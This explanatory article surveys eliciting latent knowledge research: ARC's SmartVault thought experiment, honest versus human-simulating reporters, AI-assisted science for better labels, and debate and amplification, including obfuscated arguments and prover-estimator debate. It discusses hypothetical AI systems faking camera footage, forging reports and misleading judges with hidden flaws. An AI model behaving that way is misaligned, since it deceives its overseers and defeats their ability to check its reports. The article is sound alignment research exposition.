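# Improving human understanding as a route to eliciting latent knowledge

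## What a predictive model may know but not report

Eliciting latent knowledge is an open problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their operators intend. It arises when a machine-learning model trained to forecast observations comes to rely on facts that never appear in its forecasts. Those facts are its latent knowledge. To forecast camera footage correctly, for example, a model may have to work out that a burglar has tampered with the camera, even though the footage it outputs shows an undisturbed room. The problem is to train the model to answer honestly when a person asks what happened.

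The standard statement of the problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In early 2022 ARC held a contest for solutions, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 across 56 of them. By 2024 it had dropped most of the report's approaches, and it now looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks produce their outputs. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still describes the problem using the report's two imagined ways of answering questions, one honest and one not. Some of the proposals that Christiano and colleagues examined try to fix the failure of ordinary training by raising human understanding until people can judge for themselves what the model believes.

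### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators, which nobody can operate well enough to stop a skilled thief, so its owners train an AI system to operate them. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People rate the forecasts by how good they look, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. A search then runs through many action sequences to find one whose forecast is predicted to rate highly.

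The design doesn't require anyone to understand the actions, which is both its appeal and its weakness. Some action sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal, while others let it be stolen and leave a convincing fake or feed the camera a false picture. These outcomes look the same on screen, so they get the same rating. This is worse than a random error because the search selects for high ratings, and faking a good picture may well be easier than stopping the thief.

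Christiano and colleagues recommend more cameras, which would help, but a sufficiently clever plan could defeat every sensor at once. A guard who walks in to check is also a sensor, and the system could overpower the guard and forge the report. Christiano and colleagues would also rather not live in a world where people keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system.

Their alternative is to ask the predictor. Suppose it correctly forecasts that the footage will look unchanged after a thief swaps the diamond for a replica. Something in its computation must reflect the swap, because the footage would have been different if the thief had left no replica. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they look for features of the computation like this, which track a fact and help make the forecast accurate. If the owners could ask "Is the diamond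 still on the pedestal?" and get an honest "no", they could reject the plan without learning how the theft worked.

To ask such questions, the owners add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers in ordinary language. The reporter also needs training, and people can supply correct answers only when they can tell what happened. The obvious strategy is to let a weak AI run the vault for a while. Its plans are simple and its attempts at tampering are clumsy, so people can label each case with confidence. The owners train the reporter on those labels and hope that it will still answer honestly about plans too intricate for anyone to follow. This hope seems reasonable because the predictor has already computed what happened, and reading off the result might be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

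### Two reporters with the same score

Whether the hope holds depends on what happens inside the predictor, so Christiano and colleagues use a simple test case. They assume the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. For each variable, the net gives the probability of every value given the values of the variables pointing to it. Together, these probabilities determine the probability of every combination of values for all the variables. Inference means fixing the observed variables and computing the probabilities of the rest.

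The variables in the predictor's net are the action sequence (*a*), the footage before it (*v₁*), the footage after it (*v₂*), and everything else (*z*). The predictor computes *P*(*z*, *v₂* | *v₁*, *a*) but outputs only the part about *v₂*. Any tampering it predicts is represented somewhere in *z*.

The people who label the training cases have their own Bayes net, with different variables *h*. One of these might be the diamond's location, with the values "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The labellers see *v₁*, *a* and *v₂*, infer *P*ₕ(*h* | *v₁*, *a*, *v₂*), the distribution under their net, and answer using the variables the question concerns.

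The owners want the reporter to be a direct translator, which computes each human variable as a function of the predictor's variables, *h* = *f*(*z*). If the predictor has one variable for each point in space, recording what is there, the function for the diamond's location is easy to describe. It goes through the points until one contains the diamond, then checks which human label covers that point.

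The reporter they fear is the human simulator, which doesn't use *z*. It takes *v₁*, *a* and the forecast of *v₂*, runs the human inference on them, and outputs what a person would conclude from the same evidence. Three cases show how the two reporters compare on the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
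|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond and tapes a crude photograph over the lens | Obviously a photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond by a method nobody understands and leaves a perfect fake | Apparently the diamond | Yes, wrongly | No | Yes |

Only cases like the top two can be labelled reliably for the training set, and the reporters agree on those. The labels therefore don't steer gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its error, toward the honest reporter rather than the human simulator. If a wrongly labelled case like the bottom one gets in, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues set such errors aside because they think enough care could keep them out of the training set, but even without those errors the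 two reporters would score equally well.

Nearly five years later, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the tie as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. One of their examples is a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's correct labels. It may learn to predict whether code works or what the engineer would say, and these predictions differ when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable model ends up imitating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that doesn't favor any of the equally capable models may still produce one that imitates the evaluator.

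The second result removes a guarantee but does not quantify the risk. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and the people describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out ontology mismatch, where the model's basic concepts have no simple human counterpart. Their premises suggest two possible routes to a solution. A strategy could look inside the model and favour honest mechanisms, so that it would no longer be indifferent. Or people could reduce the set of situations in which the evaluator errs, and if none were left, the theorem would not apply. Efforts to improve human understanding take the second approach.

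### The builder and the breaker

The argument so far is one round of a game that ARC uses as its research method. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker responds with a test case, describing how the predictor works inside and how the people answer questions. The builder then describes the reporter that training should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder can challenge the breaker's scenario by asking for more detail to expose a contradiction. If there is one, the breaker has to find another case. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

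The breaker needs only one plausible failure to win, however unlikely it is. Christiano and colleagues chose this worst-case standard because they fear that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability could fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and no time to invent a replacement. The standard also saves time, because researchers can discard many strategies on paper in the time it takes to build and test one.

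The natural objection is that no real network is a tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree, but they think real networks probably do something similar in places, along with much else. They also argue that it would be strange for an honest reporter to stop working just because the predictor reasoned so cleanly. They acknowledge that messiness could delay the problem, so a method that works on a tidy net of up to a billion parameters might keep working until a real network reached a trillion.

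So a win for the breaker shows that a strategy can fail, but not how often it would. ARC does not expect failure in every case. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC's 2022 follow-up, includes a toy problem set in a small grid world with two cameras, a diamond on a pressure plate and a robber who wakes after 200 time steps. ARC sees very little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn than the direct translator in this world, and expects plain training to work.

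### What counts as a failure

A breaker cannot win with just any wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues require three things of a counterexample:

1. The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
2. The answer is plainly wrong. The question has to concern something concrete, and the situation has to be a clear instance of it. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs has clearly stolen it. Someone who replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is a borderline case, and the breaker may not use it.
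3. The model knows that the answer is wrong. The best evidence is a correct forecast of an event's visible effects together with a denial that the event took place.

The last condition separates dishonesty from error. If a thief fools the predictor as well as the owners, the direct translator will wrongly report that the diamond is safe, but it will have correctly reported what the predictor believes. Friedl and colleagues make the same distinction by defining an answer as truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the value that is most probable according to the model's own picture of the world.

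These conditions limit the problem to plain questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room. ARC calls this the narrow version. The reporter does not have to decide what counts as a strawberry or teach people concepts they lack. If an AI thinks in terms of constantly changing physical fields and a person asks whether this is the chair they sat in a minute ago, the AI should say yes, unless someone has replaced that chair with an identical one.

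Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that this seemingly modest ability is enough for safety. People who can reliably find out whether they are safe can leave harder questions, such as what kind of future to want, to their wiser successors. And if it has become debatable whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. The narrow version does allow some strange cases. Suppose tiny machines in a man's brain nudged him towards "7" when someone asked him for a random number. A reporter that attributed his choice to chance would pass, because that answer wouldn't contradict any more detailed account people have of such a choice.

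### Why the cost matters

ARC does not let proposals use unlimited computation, which would make honesty easier to secure. It compares each proposal with an unaligned benchmark, the ordinary predictor that someone could train with no attempt to make it honest. A proposal is competitive if training uses a similar amount of computation to the benchmark, the finished model runs in similar time, and its forecasts are about as accurate when nobody is asking it questions. Ideally, the extra computation would also grow more slowly than the benchmark's, so that it became a smaller fraction of the total as models grew.

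ARC limits the cost because it worries about what other people will deploy. If systems that use predicted results to choose plans people can't understand turn out to be very effective, someone will have a strong incentive to deploy them despite the risks. An honest version that costs many times more would do little to reduce that incentive. The cost limit is a separate matter from whether people could learn what the model knows. A method that revealed everything the model knows at a thousand times the cost would fail ARC's test, but an owner with one diamond to protect and a large budget might still want it.

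### From better labels to better understanding

Within those limits, the first fix to try is better labels. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault by hand, tries to fool an observer watching the footage, and then labels the case, knowing what happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives an answer that contradicts the label, so training penalizes it.

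Training could still produce a reporter that imitates a more thorough colleague, one who checks for every flaw a person could think of. That reporter catches number 9 and does as well as the direct translator on everything a human operator can devise. It fails when a plan relies on something humans have no concept of, such as a fact about transistors that lets the vault corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to any engineer. More careful labelling will not expose such a plan, because the labellers lack the idea they would need. But people can learn new ideas, so perhaps AI can improve the labels by helping people understand more.

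## Using AI-assisted science to widen what people can label

A person who operates the vault by hand knows what the plan was for, which an observer can't tell from the screen. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, the operator watches the first part of the footage, picks an effect to bring about, such as a false picture on the camera, and then looks for a way to achieve it. In the example of the hundred software vulnerabilities, the operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds the plan around number 9. In the human Bayes net, the operator has unusually confident and accurate values for the few variables that the plan depends on. The observer has the same net and the same intelligence but no reason to look at those variables first, and so thinks of numbers 12, 90 and 17 instead.

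The operator can know far more than the observer without being any cleverer. For example, if someone writes a text and encrypts it, an identical person who sees only the encrypted version would take exponentially long to work out what it says. So the operator can supply correct labels where the observer's would be wrong.

Researchers have since collected training data in much this way. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes a project that trained language models to criticize other models' answers. Contractors edited model-written answers to insert subtle bugs, and were told to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for the critics and the research team to find. Each contractor then compared and rated critiques of the altered answer, already knowing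 what was wrong with it. Most of the training data came from this procedure, so its bugs were more like those people insert than those people detect in ordinary answers. The vault's operator faces a stricter version of the same limit, because nobody can deliberately insert a flaw that depends on something nobody knows.

### A reporter that checks everything

All of the operator's ideas come from the human Bayes net, so the observer could follow any plan the operator explained. A reporter that performed perfect inference in that net would therefore check every flaw and match the operator's labels without translating the predictor's representation of the diamond.

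Perfect inference would take far too much computation, so Christiano and colleagues settle for a reporter that does the best inference it can within the human Bayes net. This reporter will miss some of the operator's tricks, but they argue that the direct translator would do no better in those cases. If the predictor correctly forecast that the footage would look normal, the AI must have been able to identify the vulnerability, and a best-effort search in human terms should find it too. If the predictor missed the trick, the direct translator would also answer wrongly.

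The weak point in this argument is the step from the predictor's success to the reporter's. Checking a hundred vulnerabilities takes little computation, but the space of things an operator might think of can be exponentially large. The direct translator wouldn't have to search that space, because it can reuse inference the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this, and they can't rule out a clever set of training cases in which honest translation would need less computation than imitation to score well. They leave the idea for further research. Such cases are hard to find, because a problem too hard for the imitator may also be too hard for the predictor, as strong encryption probably would be. The counterexample therefore holds up fairly well against ordinary tricks, but less well against puzzles designed to exploit the difference in computation.

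No such reporter could detect the transistor attack, however much inference it did in the human Bayes net, because that net has no variable for the physical principles behind the attack. The reporter would say that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator would report the tampering.

A reporter trained on labels from operators, who know what they did, would still give the wrong answer if it simulated a human operator carrying out this sequence of actions. That operator would probably have hit on the sequence by chance and would be just as surprised as the observer. Christiano and colleagues concede that a lucky accident isn't the most likely explanation for such a precise sequence. The best explanation might be even worse, for example that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions. They still think training could plausibly produce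 the wrong answer, since the reporter will never have seen anything so improbable.

### Adding to the human Bayes net

If the human Bayes net lacks a variable, people can try to add it. ARC calls all the normal ways people do this "doing science", including one person reading a book, studying at school or thinking through an argument, as well as humanity making observations, proposing hypotheses and running experiments. Adding variables to a net is a crude model of learning, but Christiano and colleagues don't expect the simplification to change the outcome.

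Unaided science might not keep up with an AI that learns very quickly. The strategy is therefore to have AI assistants automate much of the work, which would speed it up and expand its scale. It has four steps:

1. The assistants investigate the world and help people understand the results, so the human Bayes net grows. This would probably happen while gradient descent was still training the predictor, so that human and machine understanding developed in parallel.
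2. An operator uses the new knowledge, again with AI help, to build attacks that nobody could have designed before. In practice, the procedure might produce an aligned AI that could take over this job from the human.
3. The operator labels what happened.
4. Training adjusts the reporter to agree with the labels.

The assistants might discover the physical principle behind the transistor attack through experiments on memory chips, and explain it well enough for the operator to use. The human Bayes net would then have a variable for the condition that causes the corruption, with an arrow from it to the contents of the camera's memory. The operator could corrupt the memory on purpose, remove the diamond and label the case "gone". A reporter that still used the old net would output "here", even with ideal inference, because nothing in that net connects those harmless-looking conditions to the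 camera. Training would penalize that reporter, while the direct translator would give the right answer as long as the predictor had modeled the attack.

This approach depends on trustworthy assistants, and an AI capable of original science might also be capable of deceiving the people it works for. Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling are proposals for avoiding this, broadly by training AI only on tasks that people can break into pieces small enough to check. Christiano and colleagues warn that nobody has fully specified these proposals and that there may be no safe way to train such assistants. For the sake of argument, they assume that the proposals work, so that the assistants do science and describe the results honestly, as best they can given their abilities, time and resources.

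Assuming that the assistants are honest and try their best is generous, and it makes the breaker's job harder, because a counterexample has to work even when the assistants are trustworthy. Christiano had already spent some time looking for obstacles to debate and amplification, and had come to think that the most severe ones would remain even in this optimistic case. Assistants that are honest and try their best may still be unable to discover everything the predictor has learned.

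### Keeping wrong labels out

More ambitious labels create more chances for the errors that favour a human simulator. To reduce the harm, Christiano and colleagues suggest more forgiving scoring. For each answer, the training procedure would generate an alternative, and it would penalize the original only if a person judged it unambiguously worse. The procedure would then not penalize an honest answer just because people were unsure.

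AI can also help as a critic that points out ways a label might be wrong, so that the labeller can leave the case out. Labellers could leave out many cases, as long as enough confident labels remained. Christiano and colleagues expect the critic's task to be relatively easy for an AI that can predict both what will happen and what people will conclude, because it would have a clear model of where the two differ. The critic only has to make people less sure, which is a more modest kind of help than teaching them new physics.

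The more data the reporter needs, the rarer labeling errors must be. With 10,000 labels, any error rate well below one in 10,000 would do, but with a billion labels the rate would have to be around one in a billion. If a few labels led training to produce the wrong reporter, people might be able to find them by their unusually large influence on its answers, then recheck or discard them.

### Better labels or better judges

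People who understand the world better could use that understanding either to label training cases for a reporter, as in the steps above, or to judge the predictor's forecasts directly, without a reporter. In the second case, a person would look at a plan and its predicted footage, consult the assistants' explanations, and decide whether the diamond was safe.

Direct judgement is more demanding because people have to recognize the attack in the plan they are considering, however intricate it is. With a reporter, they only have to be right about the training cases. If the reporter is honest, it will also tell them about plans they couldn't have judged themselves. In ARC's online discussion of the report, Cotra explained that the means of a theft can be beyond human comprehension as long as people can understand the outcome. Without an honest reporter, a judge has to work out the means or trust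 the footage.

According to a reply in the ARC discussion, ruling out bad reporters doesn't take very many high-quality examples, so people can use a great deal of computation on each one. Judging plans directly would instead take a similar effort for every plan, unless a model learned to predict the judgements, as in the original vault. In that case, the search for highly rated plans would tend to find plans that the improved judges still misunderstood.

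Direct judgement doesn't depend on how a reporter generalizes. If people understand everything relevant about a plan, they will judge it correctly. A reporter could still give a dishonest answer about the next plan, even if people understood every training case perfectly.

### Four attacks and four reporters

The table below compares four reporters on four thefts. In each case, a thief takes the diamond, the predictor understands what happened, and someone asks, "Is the diamond in the room?" The correct answer is always no.

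| Attack | Simulates the observer | Reasons best in the original human Bayes net | Reasons best in the extended human Bayes net | Direct translator | Who can label it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious: a crude photograph covers the lens | No | No | No | No | The observer |
| Known to the operator: software vulnerability 9 | Yes, wrongly | No | No | No | The operator |
| Learned with AI help: the transistor attack, after the assistants have explained the physics | Yes, wrongly | Yes, wrongly | No | No | The operator with AI help |
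| Still not understood: an attack that relies on something outside even the extended net | Yes, wrongly | Yes, wrongly | Yes, wrongly | No | Nobody |

We can check the twelve answers in the top three rows against human labels, but not the four in the bottom row. All the reporters give the same answer on the obvious attack. Vulnerability 9 exposes the one that simulates the observer, and the transistor attack exposes the one that reasons within the original net. The reporter that uses the extended net agrees with the honest reporter, the direct translator, on every case that anyone can label, so the data provides no basis for favoring the direct translator when we retrain.

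The strategy has still helped. Before the assistants explained the physics, the transistor attack belonged in the bottom row, but now either of the two remaining reporters would catch it. An owner whose AI can find only the first three kinds of attack would be safe with either reporter. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, the evaluator now errs in fewer situations, though better labels alone can't guarantee honesty while any of those situations remain.

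Perhaps people could label the bottom row without understanding the attacks. For example, they could hold back a sensor during training and use it to discover that the diamond was gone. A related suggestion in the ARC discussion was to train a component to find the extra sensor reading that would most alarm a human reviewer. Xu replied that a component trained with a particular set of held-back sensors might learn to consider only those, and so fail to report a robber who fooled them all. He also doubted that more readings would always be enough, because a person who saw tiny machines in someone's brain might not understand why they were bad.

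Ramana Kumar, another participant in the ARC discussion, proposed adding a component that suggests experiments people could understand and carry out. The component would score well if people confidently predicted the wrong result. Kumar reasoned that beliefs about the world must show up in what people expect to experience, and so doubted that any tampering could escape every such experiment.

Xu replied that people who understand the world much less well than the AI will wrongly predict the results of many experiments unrelated to the diamond. For example, they might expect nothing to happen when they combine 1,000 chemicals, but get self-replicating assemblies of proteins. Restricting the component to simpler experiments would reduce such surprises, but it could rule out the complicated imaging technique needed to expose a fake diamond. Another reply pointed out that the proposed experiment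 could tamper with the vault and so produce the evidence of tampering. Kumar accepted that the proposal needed more thought. Experiments can move some attacks out of the bottom row, but the exchange produced no procedure that would reliably move all of them.

Without labels for those attacks, the owners have to hope that a reporter trained on the upper rows stays honest on the last one. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that rely on this kind of easy-to-hard generalization, along with unsupervised methods, which don't need human labels. They built datasets around three realistic challenges to such methods. Ensembling models or combining the two approaches sometimes worked better than the alternatives, but no technique performed reliably well on all three. The tests didn't involve reporters trained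 with AI-assisted science, so they don't show that the strategy would fail, but they make it harder to assume that good labels on cases people understand will produce honest answers on cases they don't.

The other option is to keep doing science until people understand everything the predictor uses. A reporter that reasoned well enough within their extended net could then answer as accurately as the direct translator, and it would hardly matter which one training produced. The assistants would have to discover all of that knowledge and teach it to people, which Christiano and colleagues think could take much more computation than training the predictor.

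## What amplification and debate would have to achieve

Even if the assistants are as honest as ARC assumes, they may not find enough. The overseer must know, or be able to find out, everything relevant that the model knows. The vault's owners can ignore most of what the predictor has learned about shadows and dust, but if the predictor has learned that a plan swaps the diamond for a fake, they must be able to find that out too.

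### Knowing what the model knows

Christiano calls the knowledge at stake inaccessible information, which *Introduction to inaccessible information* explains as, roughly, anything a model knows that an outsider can't reliably learn. People can learn a fact either by checking it directly or by building a model that they trust on checkable facts and extending it to others, as when a forecaster with a good short-range record predicts a distant hurricane. What Alice will say next is accessible because someone can wait and listen, but what she is thinking may not be. A model could represent her thoughts in detail to predict her words, yet training it to describe those thoughts might only teach it to produce descriptions that sound right.

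An overseer can be smarter than a model and still lack a fact the model used, a problem Christiano discusses under the name informed oversight. For example, an agent that writes fiction for an overseer to score might copy a passage from an obscure book. The overseer would beat the agent at almost any task, but it hasn't searched every book, so it doesn't know the passage was copied and rewards it as original work.

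Knowing what a model knows is easier than understanding everything about how it works. Christiano's example is linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data. The fitted formula probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though choosing the coefficients by hand would be much more work than running the regression.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to turn the target into a definition. It compares a question-answering system A, such as a person with AI assistants, with some other computation C, such as the predictor. We find out what A believes by asking it. C may not answer questions at all, so the definition allows any reasonable way of inferring beliefs from what C does. If a chess program makes a move, we can assume that it is trying to win and infer which positions it rates highly. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would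 have output 0 had that number been composite, we can say that it knows the number is prime. But the knowledge must come from C and not from the method of inference, so a program that answers "yes" to everything doesn't count as knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

A then has to be better informed than C. It would be natural to require A to be more accurate on every question, but nobody could meet that standard, since even learning a true fact pushes some estimates the wrong way. Christiano uses an observer's trust instead. Let *E* stand for the observer's expectations, *E*ᴀ for A's, and *E*ᴄ for those inferred from C. A dominates C if, for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple piece of information *Φ* about the two sets of beliefs,

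*E*[*X* | *Φ*(*E*ᴀ, *E*ᴄ)] = *E*[*E*ᴀ[*X*] | *Φ*(*E*ᴀ, *E*ᴄ)].

If A dominates C, then whatever the observer learns about what A and C believe, the observer's best guess is still their estimate of A's answer. Suppose the owners' assisted overseer is 90% sure that the diamond is on the pedestal, and someone then discovers that the predictor's internal state implies a 5% chance. The overseer dominates the predictor only if we stay at 90% after this discovery, because we trust that the overseer has already weighed whatever led the predictor to 5%.

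No fixed overseer could dominate every computation, because some computations will always be more sophisticated than it is. So the definition lets the overseer's resources grow with the computation C. A procedure for building overseers is universal if, for every C, it produces an overseer that dominates C. Christiano mainly wants the overseer to be only slightly more powerful than C, which fits ARC's requirement that an honest system use few more resources than the unaligned benchmark.

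The definition depends on whose trust counts. A debate with Alice as judge can't be universal for someone who knows a fact that Alice doesn't. Because trust can be misplaced, the owners would have good reason not to expect a trick, but no guarantee that there is none. For example, if C designed a computer with a secret back door, the owners would expect the overseer to know about it if it was going to work.

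### One question, broken into parts

Iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling are proposals for building such an overseer. All three use AI to help a person with a question that is too hard to judge directly. Suppose the predicted footage shows the diamond in place and the owners ask, "Is it really there?" One way to divide up the question is:

- Did the diamond leave the room?
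  - Does any action in the plan open the door or the vent? (Read the list of actions.)
- Could the footage be false?
  - Does any action write to the camera's memory? (Compare the list with the wiring diagram.)
  - Does any action make the memory chip unreliable?
    - How hot does the chip get? (Run the same heaters and read a thermometer.)
    - At what temperature do such chips lose data? (Read the manufacturer's test results.)

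A person could answer each of the lowest-level questions without understanding the whole plan. This list is incomplete, and anyone using such a list in practice would have to argue that it covered every way to lose a diamond.

Iterated amplification begins with a weak model that can answer simple questions about as well as a person. A person splits the main question into sub-questions, gives them to copies of the model and combines the answers. The person and the copies together should do better than either would alone. A new model then learns to give the combined answer in a single step, and it answers the sub-questions in the next round. After five rounds, one quick answer about the chip stands in for a tree of questions five levels deep that nobody has written out. The overseer at each stage is a person helped by the previous model, so the overseer is supposed to stay ahead of the model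 being trained.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest in which two agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. For example, one agent says that the diamond is there. The other says that the footage can't be trusted, then that the chip fails, then that the chip reaches 140 degrees. The owner, as judge, reads the thermometer and declares a winner. The judge examines only one path through the tree of questions, from the main question down to a single checkable fact. A false answer has to rest on a false sub-answer, and the opponent is rewarded for leading the judge to it. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that debate is closely related to iterated amplification.

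In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, a reward model learns to predict how people would rate an agent's behaviour, and the agent is trained to score well on it. People first train agents on narrow tasks, such as reading wiring diagrams or estimating chip temperatures. These agents then supply evidence that helps people rate the behaviour of an agent with a harder job, such as planning the vault's actions, without anyone having to lay out a full tree of questions.

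Early theory made debate look powerful. Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as an algorithm whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the length of the question. With ideal debaters, such a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems whose solution seems to need exponentially many steps. A later rule lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent, to catch claims whose meaning shifts during the debate. This extends the result to NEXP, a class of problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

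The owner with the thermometer has learned the correct verdict and one fact about a chip. That may be enough to label the case, but it doesn't teach the owner why heat corrupts the memory or how to spot a similar attack later. A debate can thus produce a correct label without giving the owner the understanding needed to add a variable to the human Bayes net. Sam Bowman, describing a debate project at Anthropic in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, set the stronger goal that every answer people rely on should rest on a case in which a human fully understood why the answer was correct.

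### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Around 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on debates between people about physics problems involving icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges came from an online work platform, and many were inattentive. The researchers therefore kept only careful people who needed help with the physics, meaning those who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong.

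Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. They required explicit claims so that debaters couldn't dodge questions, and they let opponents debate an argument's overall implication in case it was false even though each statement was true. Even under the new rules, a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument.

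Formal logic gives a small example. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim *F*, and picks an unrelated statement *D* that is about 50% likely to be true. The debater then offers two claims in support:

1. *D* implies *F*.
2. If *D* implies *F*, then *F* is true.

Together they prove *F*, so at least one must be false. If *D* is true, the first claim is false, since a true statement can't imply a false one. If *D* is false, the first claim is true, since a false statement implies anything, and the second is false. Either way exactly one claim is false, and someone who doesn't know whether *D* is true can only guess which.

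The debater can split both claims again in the same way, using a new statement for each. A true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim into one true and one false. Two rounds therefore give four claims and ten rounds give 1,024, with only one false claim in either case. After ten rounds, a judge who checks a claim at random will find it sound 99.9% of the time. A judge who checks a hundred different claims has less than a 10% chance of finding the false one.

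The honest debater may have some other reason to be certain that *F* is false. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, the product of two very large primes. A fast test proves that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that there are no factors below some value *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which, because nobody can find the factors. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that there must be a mistake somewhere in the proof that the test works.

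Barnes and Christiano don't think that example would defeat debate, because a judge might notice that factoring is notoriously hard while the test is much easier to prove. The obfuscated physics arguments were more troubling because honest ones looked much like them. Two honest trees had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument expanded. At the lowest level, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was nearly 100% or 96% certain, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. An obfuscated argument passes almost every check that a correct one would, so a few checks won't distinguish them.

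One commenter suggested opening a second debate about whether the argument had been built to hide an error. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted it would always work. For example, a physicist may distrust an approach because they have learned from hundreds of earlier problems that it gets messy, and that experience is hard to convey to a judge.

Obfuscation limits which arguments people can trust. People could check every step of an argument that is written out in full, but its length can't far exceed what the debaters can write. In complexity theory terms, limiting debaters to realistic computing power reduces the reach of debate from PSPACE to MA, the problems for which someone can write down a complete proof of manageable length and a checker with access to random numbers can verify it. People could also rely on robust arguments, whose conclusions are wrong only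 if many steps are. If a conclusion drawn from 1,024 steps could be wrong only when a third of them were, ten random checks would expose a mistake in a wrong conclusion's argument about 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is either short enough or robust enough.

Amplification has a similar weakness. Someone can break a question into parts that the model can't answer, and the resulting tree of wrong guesses may look like a good one unless a person goes through all of it.

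### Making the other side find the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed which debater has to locate an error. One agent, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. After the prover has answered the main question and the estimator has given its probability, each round proceeds as follows:

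1. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. These are joint probabilities, so it can also express a belief such as "exactly one of these four is false".
3. The prover earns a reward if the new probabilities are inconsistent with the old one in the direction it named. A larger inconsistency earns more, and the prover loses if it named the wrong direction.
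4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the next round is about that subclaim. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose a prover divides a false claim into four subclaims and hides one error where neither side can find it. The estimator can give each subclaim a 25% chance of being false without identifying the false one. The prover gains much only if it points to a probability that is badly off, and it will probably pick a true subclaim, where the estimator is off by 25 percentage points. If the prover hides the error again, the gap in the next round is at most one sixteenth, or about 6 points. Obfuscation no longer helps the prover, because if it can't find the flaw, it can't exploit the estimator's ignorance of it either.

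Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can, with limited extra computation, hold any dishonest prover to a low average reward by learning probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth on average. For an honest prover to be sure of winning, it must also be able to answer every subclaim in its argument, and the argument must be stable.

Stability measures how robust an argument is. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. The majority would be overturned if a sixth of all the studies flipped, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If those were picked at random, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being overturned and the majority would certainly change,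 so *ρ* is 4. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be correct is much less robust. If exactly one step, chosen at random, were wrong, each step would have only a 0.1% chance of being wrong but the conclusion would always fail, so *ρ* is 1,000.

A revision in July 2026 corrected the definition of stability after three of the paper's authors found an error in the main theorem. The original definition bounded changes in conditional probabilities, where the chance of one subclaim depends on the others. The corrected definition bounds the chance that each subclaim, taken by itself, is wrong.

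The protocol errs on the side of rejecting unstable arguments. Vault owners would usually prefer that to accepting a fake diamond, though a system that rejected most good plans would be hard to sell. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the stability requirement by arguing that, because human judgements are imprecise, people should distrust any conclusion that depends on an exact combination of many of them.

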